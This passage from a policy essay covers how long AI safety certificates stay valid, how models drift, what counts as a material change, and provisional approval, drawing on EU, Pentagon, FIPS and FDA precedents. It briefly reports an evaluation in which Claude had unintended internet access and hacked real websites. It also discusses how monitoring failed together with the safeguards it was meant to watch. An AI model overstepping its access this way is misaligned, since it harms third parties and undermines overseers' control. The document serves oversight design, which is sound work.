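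The same report had a worse problem, because it did not account for the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the gap ran from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected all traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. In August, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The filters were already off when Anthropic issued that verdict, so a shorter validity period would not have prevented the error.

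Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that since October 8, 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash from September could have been entirely correct, but anyone who now requests that model by name gets a different one. An expiry date is useful only against this kind of failure, in which a correct audit stops applying because the model has been replaced.

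Age alone is a poor guide to whether evidence still holds. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared, but it did not conclude that the evidence was obsolete. A 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about what happened at the time, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it tested a product that switches between models.

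### Dates, events and live certificates

Most schemes set a fixed end date, and some add checks along the way.

| Scheme | What it covers | Longest validity | Checks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | High-risk AI systems that an outside body has assessed | Five years for AI in products under existing EU safety law, four years for other uses | Periodic audits of the provider |
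| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | Three years | Yearly |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | One year | Tests at least every three months |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools | One year | None |

None of these covers a frontier model itself. The AI Act has no certificate for general-purpose models, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company governs its AI. Anthropic holds that certification. If Model B's developer offered the same one, the authority would learn that the company has procedures for managing risk, but not what the company found by following them. Three years is reasonable for procedures, which change slowly. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers products that change much faster, so its quarterly tests probably matter more than its end date. Illinois's yearly audits of large developers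 also follow a fixed schedule.

A second approach is to end the certificate when a particular event occurs. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system complies. If a system goes on learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

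The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effect they could have. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Model B's developer could propose such a plan for its filters, which it may want to update every week. The authority might agree that the certificate stays valid after an update if the new filter stops at least as many of a fixed set of attacks as the old one. The authority would have to keep those attacks secret, or the developer could tune the filter to them.

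Brundage and colleagues go further and propose live certification. Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the model. The company would keep current records of those conditions and warn auditors of upcoming changes, and a material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues would also check different things at different speeds:

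- Governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year
- Training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen
- The behaviour and settings of the running system continuously, by automated monitoring

They concede that AI systems may change far more often than products in other regulated industries, and that some changes in behaviour are subtle or gradual.

Someone also has to show whether a change matters. In aviation, the DO-330 standard governs the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-330, a change invalidates the earlier approval unless the applicant shows that it does not. The paper finds that AI governance documents instead stay valid by default. It proposes that each document state which events end its validity, when it expires if none of them happens first, and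 who must start the review. An authority could add all three to Model B's certificate at almost no cost.

Anthropic updates its public risk analysis both on a schedule and in response to certain models. Its Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, each report describes Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic does not publish a new report with each new model, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. For example, the safety report issued with Claude Opus 4.8 has sections on how the model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report.

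Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, and a new filter, a new tool or a new jailbreak doesn't trigger an analysis. The company promises to keep its safeguards in line with what it has described or to record the differences, but it generally records them in the next report, which could be months later.

### How fast a result decays

Suppose that changes large enough to undo an audit result arrive at random, every four months on average. The chance that none has arrived by time *t* after the tests is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average interval between changes. After six months this chance is e^(−1.5), or 22%. It falls below 90% after only about 13 days. For any average interval, it falls below 90% after about a tenth of that interval.

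Now suppose monitoring detects nine in ten of these changes as soon as they happen, and each detection suspends the certificate. Undetected changes then occur on average once every 40 months, so the chance that none has occurred after six months is e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

| Time since the tests | No change that undoes the result | No such change unnoticed, if monitoring catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
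| 13 days | 90% | 99% |
| 1 month | 78% | 98% |
| 3 months | 47% | 93% |
| 6 months | 22% | 86% |
| 12 months | 5% | 74% |

Monitoring makes the certificate more trustworthy but doesn't keep it valid for longer. With these figures, there is a 74% chance that monitoring will catch at least one such change within six months, leading to the certificate's suspension, so the developer will probably have to pay for retesting.

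A certificate's validity period should start when the tests are run, because the signature can come much later. Anthropic published its August Risk Report 30 days after the report's coverage date of July 15. The blogger thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a gap like that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. METR's review of the misalignment section, by Jurkovic and colleagues, appeared 97 days after the coverage date. If changes that make the report inaccurate occurred once every four months on average, it would have had a 78% chance of still being accurate when it was published and a 45% chance when the review appeared.

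A full evaluation has the same problem. If it takes five months, there is only a 29% chance that its earliest results still hold at the end. The authority therefore cannot require a new full evaluation every few weeks and has to rely on monitoring and partial retests.

The four-month figure is an assumption. An authority could replace it with an estimate by counting the changes in the developer's records for the past year that would have invalidated the last evaluation. Three such changes would give an average interval of four months, but with a 95% confidence interval of about six weeks to 19 months. The chance of going six months without such a change could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 73%.

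The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. One update often changes the model, its filters and its tools together. If the same number of changes came in pairs, one pair every eight months on average, the chance of six months without a change would rise to 47%. If a change came exactly every four months, the chance would be zero, although a certificate issued just after one change would be safe until the next one.

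The rates of change can themselves change. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause like that should reduce the number of new models and may well increase the number of changes to filters. In its August report, Anthropic also listed as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which a record of small changes would not predict.

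The nine-in-ten figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it treats monitoring as independent of the failure it is meant to detect. At Anthropic, the setting that switched off the biological filters also switched off the logging, so the monitoring failed at the same time as the safeguard. thezvi describes another case at Anthropic, in which Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. An authority should ask for a test of the monitoring in which someone makes a harmless change without warning the people who are supposed to detect it.

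Despite these weaknesses, the calculation is useful because it ties a certificate's length to how often changes make it inaccurate, which a developer can give evidence about. For a six-month certificate with no monitoring and a 90% chance of staying accurate, a developer would need to show that such changes happen less than once in about 57 months.

### How often models change

Few developers could show that. Four months is already generous if a certificate covers whatever a company offers under a product name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months, about one every two months. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 less than a month after Facchini had tested it. Between its February and August Risk Reports, Anthropic began selling at least two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable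 5, and by mid-September it was offering Fable 5.1. If changes that undo a result came every two months, the chance of going six months without one would be 5%.

However, a new release does not affect the certificate of an older version that stays on sale. For example, OpenAI offers a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025 and does not plan to shut it down until January 2027. A certificate should therefore name a dated version instead of a product.

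A model's behavior can change even when its dated version name stays the same. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models act as venture capital investors and judge the same business pitch with the founder's name and university varied. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a hosting company had dropped a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as strong as before. Facchini can't say why, because the 2025 responses did not identify the model that had answered. Facchini also ran each test only once or twice, so some of the difference may be noise. Bias in investment decisions may drift faster or slower than the ability to hack.

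The general finding held up better than the measurement. Every model, including the successors, favoured elite founders at every date, though DeepSeek's successor did so by funding them more often instead of giving them much more money. Findings about dangerous abilities may persist in a similar way. Companies build new models to do more, so a fail will probably stay accurate for longer than a pass. A finding that a family of models can write working attacks is likely to remain true of the next release, while a finding that it can't may not.

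Changes to the system around a model are harder to see. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, the model had a new safety filter but the same weights, so a certificate that identified only the weights would not have reflected the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, which OpenAI can point to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

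An authority can't count on providers to tell it when a model changes. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from nothing to six months, and that no contract in the study guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In the two cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral had policies of six months' notice but gave three. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found that eight kept a public log of changes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the safety evaluation. Providers could technically do so, since the hosting company Replicate labels each model version with a code calculated from its contents. For Model B, the authority should make notice of changes a condition of the certificate and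 require a log that its own staff can inspect.

Some changes happen outside the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. The goal was to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. If outsiders build something similar, a filter that held up against skilled people in June may fail in December even if nobody has changed it. Better elicitation can also make the results of ability tests out of date. AISI, for example, found that larger computing budgets brought out hacking skills that smaller ones had missed. Monitoring the model can't detect either kind of change because the model is the same, so someone has to follow the research and repeat the old tests with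 new methods.

### What counts as a material change

Every event trigger depends on a definition of material change, but there is no agreed definition. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, while there is no consensus on how large a gain in an AI system's abilities should require a new certificate. Abraham and Bucknall find that rules such as the EU's code of practice use words like "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or test again.

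One proposal would replace the single period of validity with three kinds of trigger. A jump in ability, a large change in refusals or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents. A change to a component, such as a filter, a tool or the instructions the company gives the model, would require a log entry. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and its proponents expect companies to optimise for whatever tests the thresholds use.

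Drift is fairly easy to measure. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the same requests through the old and new versions of a system and counting the share whose outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer. That share has to be compared with how often the outcome changes when the same version is run twice. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave inconsistent results 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, so a drift of 4% might be ordinary inconsistency. The measure also misses changes in content, since a vague answer and a dangerously detailed one both count as answers.

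The size of a change doesn't show whether it matters either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their earlier versions. The companies could have stopped them refusing harmless questions, or could have weakened a safeguard. To tell which, the authority would have to read the requests the models used to refuse.

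A workable alternative is to judge each change against the claims in the coverage table. A change is material to a claim if it could make the evidence for that claim wrong. The developer then has to repeat only the part of the evaluation that supports that claim.

| Change | Claims it reopens | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, same model | Resistance to published and new jailbreaks | Attacks on the filter |
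| A new jailbreak method found by outsiders | Resistance to jailbreaks | Attacks that use the method |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | Hacking, control of agents inside the company | Agent tests with the tool |
| Better elicitation methods | Hacking, biological weapons, hidden abilities | Ability tests with the new methods |
| Further training | Every claim about the model's abilities and behaviour | All tests of the model |
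| New systems for storing the weights | Protection of the weights | Access records, attempted break-ins |

This still requires judgment, because a developer may not realise that a tool makes the model better at hacking. Following the aviation default, the authority could treat every change on such a list as material unless the developer shows otherwise. Small filter changes would then cause the most paperwork, but a plan agreed in advance could cover them.

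### A short certificate doesn't deepen a test

The chance that a certificate is accurate is the chance that its result was right when issued, multiplied by the chance that nothing has made it wrong since. Model B's developer may argue that a three-week audit is acceptable because its certificate lasts only six months, and may offer to cut that to one month, but a shorter period raises only the second chance.

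Suppose the authority thinks the full evaluation has a 95% chance of being right about hacking and the three-week audit has a 70% chance. With the monitoring described above, a six-month-old full evaluation has an 82% chance of still being right (0.95 × 0.86). The three-week audit has at most a 70% chance, even on the day the auditors sign it.

The developer has a better argument if nobody monitors the model, because a recent light audit can then be worth more than an old full evaluation. A one-month-old audit would have a 55% chance of being accurate (0.70 × 0.78), compared with 21% for a six-month-old full evaluation (0.95 × 0.22). But neither figure is high enough to rely on, and adding monitoring improves the full evaluation far more than shortening the certificate improves the audit.

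Renewing the certificate every month wouldn't help much either. If the auditors test a version that refuses dangerous requests, they will miss the same hidden ability every time. A short period limits how long a dangerous model stays on sale only if the next test could find the danger. That is a reason to grant provisional approval while a deeper evaluation is under way, but the developer hasn't asked for such approval.

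Frequent testing can also make each test shallower. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) recounts that one round finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and that the company then moved to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the policy's change log, Anthropic adds that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. This explanation is plausible, since a team that is always preparing the next report has less time to find new problems, though a company also has an interest in being tested less often.

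The authority would do better to set a separate validity period for each of Model B's claims, counted from the date of the tests. The finding that the filters block the published jailbreaks could stay valid for as long as the developer's automated weekly tests kept confirming it. The claims about skilled attackers, hacking and biological weapons, which the audit supports only weakly, should lapse after six months, or sooner if a change reopens them. The other four claims have no finding behind them, so no validity period applies.

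## Approving first and completing the evaluation later

Model B's developer could ask to sell the model while evaluators finish the evaluation, rather than keep arguing that its audit is good enough.

An authority that approves a system before its full evaluation is complete grants provisional approval. Unlike an equivalence finding, provisional approval still requires the developer to complete the full evaluation. The authority admits that evidence is missing and accepts the risk for a limited time, for a reason it should be able to state.

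Provisional approval is usually better than treating a thin audit as equivalent to a full evaluation, because it obliges somebody to keep looking for the missing evidence, while a finding of equivalence ends the search. An authority under pressure to let a model through may still prefer to declare equivalence, because provisional approval looks like the weaker decision. The obligation's usefulness depends on the terms of the approval and on whether anyone enforces them.

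### Three existing rules

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the three written for AI. It covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models like Model B. Providers normally have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The text published by the Council of the European Union allows a country's market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale there, to let a system onto the national market before that assessment is finished.

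The applicant must justify the request, and the only "exceptional reasons" accepted are public security, the life and health of people, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts for a "limited period" while the assessment continues. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, who have 15 calendar days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the authorisation is justified, and the national authority must withdraw it if it is not.

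The authority must also conclude that the system complies with the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 postpones the assessment without changing those requirements. This condition is awkward because the assessment is the usual way to find out whether a system complies, and the article doesn't specify how much evidence is enough without it.

In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and apply for authorisation during or after the use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. A provider whose assessment takes too long faces no comparable penalty. Article 46 requires completion "without undue delay", but it sets no maximum period and doesn't rule out a second period.

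The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a rule with much more precise limits. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive military information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, each worth one, three or five points, and a contractor starts with 110 points and loses the value of each requirement it doesn't meet. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out when a contractor with gaps can still get "conditional" status:

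- It must score at least 80% of the maximum, or 88 points.
- It can postpone only one-point requirements. The one exception is encryption that works but lacks federal validation, which costs three points.
- It can't postpone any of six named requirements, which include having a system security plan and controlling physical access.

The contractor lists the gaps in a plan and has 180 days to close them. The Pentagon's final rule in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that it can win contracts during that time. A second assessment then checks only the postponed items. If the contractor hasn't passed it within the 180 days, the conditional status expires automatically. The government can then use its ordinary remedies for breach of contract, and the contractor can't win new work at that level until it earns a new status.

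Two smaller provisions remove reasons to delay. Final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, so a contractor gains no time by closing its gaps late. A contractor also needs final Level 2 status before it can begin the Level 3 assessment. An AI authority could copy the second provision by refusing to let a provisionally approved model serve as the reference for a later model.

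The third rule concerns cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. US agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under a federal standard, now FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and then NIST, the US standards agency, reviews the laboratory's work. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page acknowledged "a significant backlog" in these reviews and offered an interim validation to vendors that didn't want to wait.

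To qualify for interim validation, a module had to have reached NIST before January 2024, and the laboratory had to have fully tested it, recommended it and signed an extra checklist, according to SafeLogic's *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option*. The certificate carried the words "Interim Validation" and lasted two years instead of the usual five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, attributes the shorter period to reduced assurance, because NIST reviewed these modules less rigorously. According to NIST's *FIPS 140 Validation* page, if NIST does not receive a follow-up submission before the two years end, it moves the module to its historical list. Agencies should not buy modules on that list for new systems.

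| | AI Act, Article 46 | Conditional cybersecurity status | Interim FIPS validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for going early | Exceptional public need | None required | Backlog at NIST |
| Evidence needed first | Authority concludes that the system complies | 80% of the maximum score and no serious gaps | Complete laboratory tests |
| Time limit | "Limited period" | 180 days | Two years |
| If the holder misses the deadline | Not specified | Status expires, no new contracts at that level | Module moves to the historical list |

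The interim validation was the least risky of the three, because the tests were complete and only the government's full review was missing. The AI equivalent would be a developer whose five-month evaluation had ended but whose authority hadn't finished reading the report, and Model B is far from that position.

### How such promises have turned out

Article 46 has no track record yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It did so partly because technical standards were late and national assessment bodies were taking longer than planned to set up. Article 46 remains in force, but the requirements it allows exceptions to do not apply yet.

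The Pentagon had a similar shortage. From November 10, 2026, many contractors would have needed an outside assessor for Level 2. On July 13 the Department of War suspended that phase, and Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that officials partly blamed a lack of approved assessors. For now contractors assess themselves. Those with conditional status still have 180 days to close their gaps, but they now check for themselves that they have done so.

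The history of self-assessment in this field isn't reassuring. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Justice Department alleged that from 2018 to 2024 the companies claimed payment while knowing that they hadn't met the security terms of their contracts, failed to carry out plans to correct the gaps, and submitted inaccurate assessments. The companies settled, so these remain allegations, and most of the alleged conduct predates conditional status. Still, the case suggests that a written plan to correct gaps later doesn't guarantee that a company will correct them.

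Most contractors seem to have kept pursuing certification after the suspension. In a survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed it or slowed down considerably. The assessment firm Redspin ran the survey, and the respondents are probably keener on certification than the average contractor. Cost is one reason to delay. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who was told that preparing for Level 2, paying the assessor and making repairs would cost just under $200,000.

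Drug regulators have been approving first for much longer. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Since 2006 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has recommended "conditional" authorisations, which last one year unless the European Commission renews them.

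| Approvals | Total | Converted to ordinary approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All FDA accelerated approvals, 1992–2021 | 278 | About half | About 13% | 104 (37%) |
| FDA accelerated approvals for cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| EMA conditional authorisations, 2006–2016 | 30 | 11 (37%) | 2 (7%) | 17 (57%) |

The first row comes from a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department. Of the 104 unresolved approvals, 35 had a trial past its original completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. The second row comes from Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), who followed cancer approvals for at least five years. The seven unresolved cases had been open for a median of 6.3 years. In the EMA's own ten-year review, the 11 conversions took about four years on average, and the two withdrawals were for commercial reasons. Many of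 the European cases were unresolved because they were recent.

Conversion didn't always mean that a drug had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Liu and colleagues found that only 20 of the 46 cancer approvals (43%) had led to a trial showing this, so at least nine of the 29 conversions rested on weaker evidence, usually another surrogate. In a slightly larger group, the FDA converted one approval despite a negative trial. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it required only that the full evaluation be completed, whatever the results. Before it grants approval, it should write down which results would make it withdraw the model.

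Early approvals of cancer drugs tended to be confirmed or withdrawn sooner when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval. In a 2022 review, FDA officials found that conversion to full approval took a median of 3.1 years for these drugs and 5.5 years for the others. Withdrawal took 3.8 years and 7.3 years, respectively. These differences are large, but the groups may differ in other ways, since a company that starts its trial early may also be better organised.

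The FDA approved Lartruvo, for a rare cancer, in October 2016, after its confirmatory trial had enrolled all its patients. In January 2019 the trial showed no survival benefit, and the European Commission revoked the drug's authorisation that summer. Makena, meant to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on sale until 2023. In late 2022, Congress responded to cases like this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by giving it a faster withdrawal procedure.

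Annual renewal hasn't always been a strong check either. The European Commission conditionally authorised Translarna, a drug for a form of muscular dystrophy, in 2014. Follow-up studies didn't confirm that it worked, and from 2023 the EMA's experts repeatedly recommended against renewal, but the Commission ended the authorisation only in March 2025. Patients had no similar treatment and understandably campaigned to keep the drug, which made ending the authorisation much harder than a yearly expiry date would suggest.

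The EU also extended its temporary equivalence decision for British clearing houses because its banks depended on them. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one of them fails, and those in London handle most swaps in euros. When the Brexit transition ended, the Commission recognised the UK's rules from January 2021 to June 2022, to give European banks 18 months to move business to clearing houses in the EU. It then extended the decision to June 2025, and later to June 2028, for a total of seven and a half years. Strictly this was an equivalence finding with an end date, since the Commission wasn't waiting for evidence about British rules, but it is a good example of why deadlines fail. The banks hadn't moved enough business, and cutting them off from London would have hurt the EU's own financial system.

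### How much exposure a delay adds

The earlier screening example had a missed-failure rate of 2.3%. If an authority gave provisional approval to 1,000 models that had passed that lighter assessment, 23 failing models would go into service. The exposure is the number of approvals times the missed-failure rate times the months until the full evaluation removes the failing models:

exposure = 1,000 × 0.023 × 5 = 115 model-months

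If the full evaluation slips from five months to fifteen, the exposure rises to 345 model-months. Nobody will approve 1,000 frontier models soon, but at the same failure rate there is a 50% chance that at least one of 30 approved models would fail.

| How the full evaluation goes | Average time a failing model stays in service | Exposure per 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on the day of approval, ends on time | 5 months | 115 model-months |
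| Always takes fifteen months | 15 months | 345 |
| Takes fifteen months in a third of cases | 8.3 months | 192 |
| Starts two months before approval | 3 months | 69 |
| Starts on the day of approval, and evaluators report each failure when they find it | 2.5 months | 58 |

The last row assumes that evaluators are equally likely to find a failure at any point in the five months and that the authority acts the day they find it. It suggests an authority should ask for results as they come in and have evaluators test for the worst dangers first.

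The third row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that sound and failing models are equally likely to be delayed. A developer that suspects its model will fail has the most to gain from delay. If only the 23 failing models were delayed, the authority could report that 977 of the 1,000 evaluations (98%) finished on time, but the exposure would still be 345 model-months.

A developer could answer that this calculation leaves out the benefits of earlier release. The 977 sound models would each reach the public five months sooner, which gives 4,885 model-months of use, or about 42 for every month of a failing model. On these figures, provisional approval is worthwhile if a month of a failing model does less than 42 times as much harm as a month of a sound model does good. That may well be true for a model that occasionally gives bad tax advice, but it is hard to believe for one that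 could help someone make a biological weapon. If the evaluations of failing models take fifteen months instead of five, the ratio drops from 42 to 14.

The 2.3% figure applies only to risks that the lighter assessment looked for. For a risk it ignored, the rate is the base rate, which is 10% in the same example. At that rate, 1,000 approvals would put 100 failing models in service, for a total of 500 model-months if the evaluation is on time and 1,500 if it is delayed to fifteen months. This would apply to the developer of Model B for loss of control and information security.

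Counting model-months also treats all models alike. For harms that grow with use, such as fraud, the authority should multiply model-months by the number of users. Limiting a provisional model to 1,000 users instead of ten million cuts the exposure by a factor of 10,000, which is more than faster evaluation could achieve. For a harm that needs only one determined user, who the users are matters much more than how many there are.

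### What carries over to AI

AI developers can seldom use the argument for accelerated drug approval. A patient with an untreatable cancer may die before the confirmatory trial ends, and that patient both takes the risk and may benefit. Releasing a frontier model early mostly benefits its developer and customers, but a cyberattack or epidemic it enables could harm people who never used it. The reasons in Article 46 are a better guide for AI because they concern the public interest. A security team that needs a new model to find flaws in hospital software before attackers do might qualify, but a developer should not qualify because a competitor is launching next week.

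Even a good reason to approve a model before its evaluation is complete usually justifies only a limited release. The security team's need is a reason to give Model B to security teams, just as Article 46 covers a specific system in one country. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows that a company can withhold a model from the general public.

Approving first and completing the evaluation later is in some respects easier with AI than with medicine. Once a drug is on sale, patients are reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so the approval slows the study meant to confirm it. Evaluators can test an AI model just as well while other people are using it. A company can also switch off a model on its own servers in an afternoon, whereas recalling a drug means reaching pharmacies and patients.

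But nobody can recall published weights, so a failed evaluation in month five would come too late. The number of months in the exposure sum would no longer depend on the evaluation. Twenty-three failing models with open weights would add up to 1,380 model-months after five years, and more after that. An authority could not enforce a deadline, so a developer who plans to publish the weights needs a full evaluation first, not provisional approval.

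Theft of the weights during the provisional period has the same effect as publishing them, so the authority shouldn't postpone the evidence on protecting them either. The model's outputs can also remain in use after the model is withdrawn. The AI Act requires a refused system's results to be discarded, which a police force with one database can do, but nobody could collect the instructions and code that a chatbot had given to strangers.

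Developers also replace AI models quickly, so they could avoid finishing an evaluation in a way that drug companies can't. If evaluating Model B takes five months and the developer replaces Model B with Model C in month four, it could argue that Model B's evaluation no longer needs finishing and ask for provisional approval of Model C. By repeating this, it could stay on the market for years without completing an evaluation. Under the Pentagon's rule, a contractor whose conditional status expires can't win new work at that level. Similarly, an AI developer should get no second provisional approval while it owes an evaluation on the first, and the original deadline should apply to any successor.

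### Conditions for granting it

Before granting approval, the authority should check that the full evaluation has begun. The evaluators should already have more than a signed contract: they should have the access they need, including a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and should have started testing. Checking for this is the clearest lesson from the cancer drugs, and it also reveals any shortage of evaluators while the model is still off the market. If no qualified team is free for eight months, the developer can't complete the evaluation within a six-month approval.

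The authority should also decide what the developer can't postpone. The percentage score in the Pentagon's rule is the part least worth copying, because results on separate claims can't be added up, as in the coverage table. The rule's list of requirements that nobody can defer is more useful. For AI, the list should contain any claim whose failure could cause irreversible harm, and any claim that evaluators can check in a few days, since there is little reason to wait for those.

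The number and kind of users should depend on the missing evidence. If the gap concerns skilled attackers getting past the filters, the developer could sell only to a few hundred vetted organisations. A limit on customers doesn't restrict the developer's own use of the model, so if the gap concerns loss of control, the authority has to limit what the model does inside the company, for example by barring it from running unattended. Limiting users also makes the deadline more believable. Translarna and the clearing houses stayed because many people had come to rely on them, and an authority will find it easier to cut off 300 customers who knew the end date than 30 million who didn't.

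Monitoring can shorten the exposure if it catches harmful use before the evaluators find the weakness behind it. The developer should report incidents and the evaluation's progress to the authority at least monthly, and the evaluators should be able to report directly. The authority would then learn in month two if the work was behind schedule. It still shouldn't accept monitoring in place of the missing tests, since the evaluation is partly meant to test whether the monitoring works.

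The permission should expire automatically on a set date. If it continues until the authority withdraws it, the authority has to build a case and defend it against objections from the developer and its customers, which took the FDA more than two years with Makena. With automatic expiry, the developer has to produce the evidence to stay on the market. A developer could then lose its permission because the evaluators were slow. The FIPS rule partly addresses this by penalising a vendor only for submitting late, so a module isn't removed because of delays in NIST's own review. An AI authority could allow one short extension, published with its reasons, if the developer has supplied everything on time and the results so far raise no concerns. OSHA similarly limits its temporary variances to two renewals.

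The certificate should also be plainly labeled as interim, as the interim FIPS ones were. A customer or foreign regulator who sees "approved" will assume the evaluation is complete.

If Model B's developer applied on these terms, three checks would have to come before approval. Confirming that the auditors tested the model going on sale takes only a few days. Checking who has access to the weights, and trying to steal them, would take longer, but the authority shouldn't defer this because a stolen model can't be recovered. The auditors would also need to repeat their hacking and biology tests on a version that doesn't refuse requests, which might take a couple of weeks, and a bad result should stop the application. The developer could then reasonably postpone the long campaign by skilled attackers if it sold only to vetted customers, and the review of how staff respond to misbehaving agents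 if it stopped letting Model B work unattended for days.

It is harder to decide whether the tests for hidden abilities belong before or after approval. Evaluators with access to the model's internals could begin them before approval, but they may not have a confident answer even in month five. A deadline only helps if somebody knows how to produce the evidence by then, so the authority would have to judge the claim about hidden abilities the same way now as it would at the end of a full evaluation.

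## Making, recording and withdrawing the decision

Neither the developer of Model B nor the firm that ran the three-week audit should decide whether the audit can replace the full evaluation. The developer wants to sell the model, and the firm wants its certificates to be worth buying. The auditors can describe accurately what they tested, but they didn't examine half of the claims in the coverage table, and they have a reason to think the omissions don't matter much.

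The FAA took a similar risk with the 737 MAX when it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that some of those employees knew of but did not tell the FAA about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic.

Public bodies can have the same conflict. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a federal bill drafted in June 2026 under which CAISI would both test frontier models and run the scheme for private auditors. If a developer offered a CAISI test in place of a private audit, CAISI would be judging its own work, so another official would have to decide whether to accept the test.

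### Vetting the evaluators

An authority needs some view of the auditor to judge an audit. American proposals would have the government license evaluators, register them, or set up a body to inspect their work.

The licensing proposal comes from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year. The auditors would be private "independent verification organisations" licensed by CAISI. The sponsors then split up the draft, and Obernolte introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill in July.

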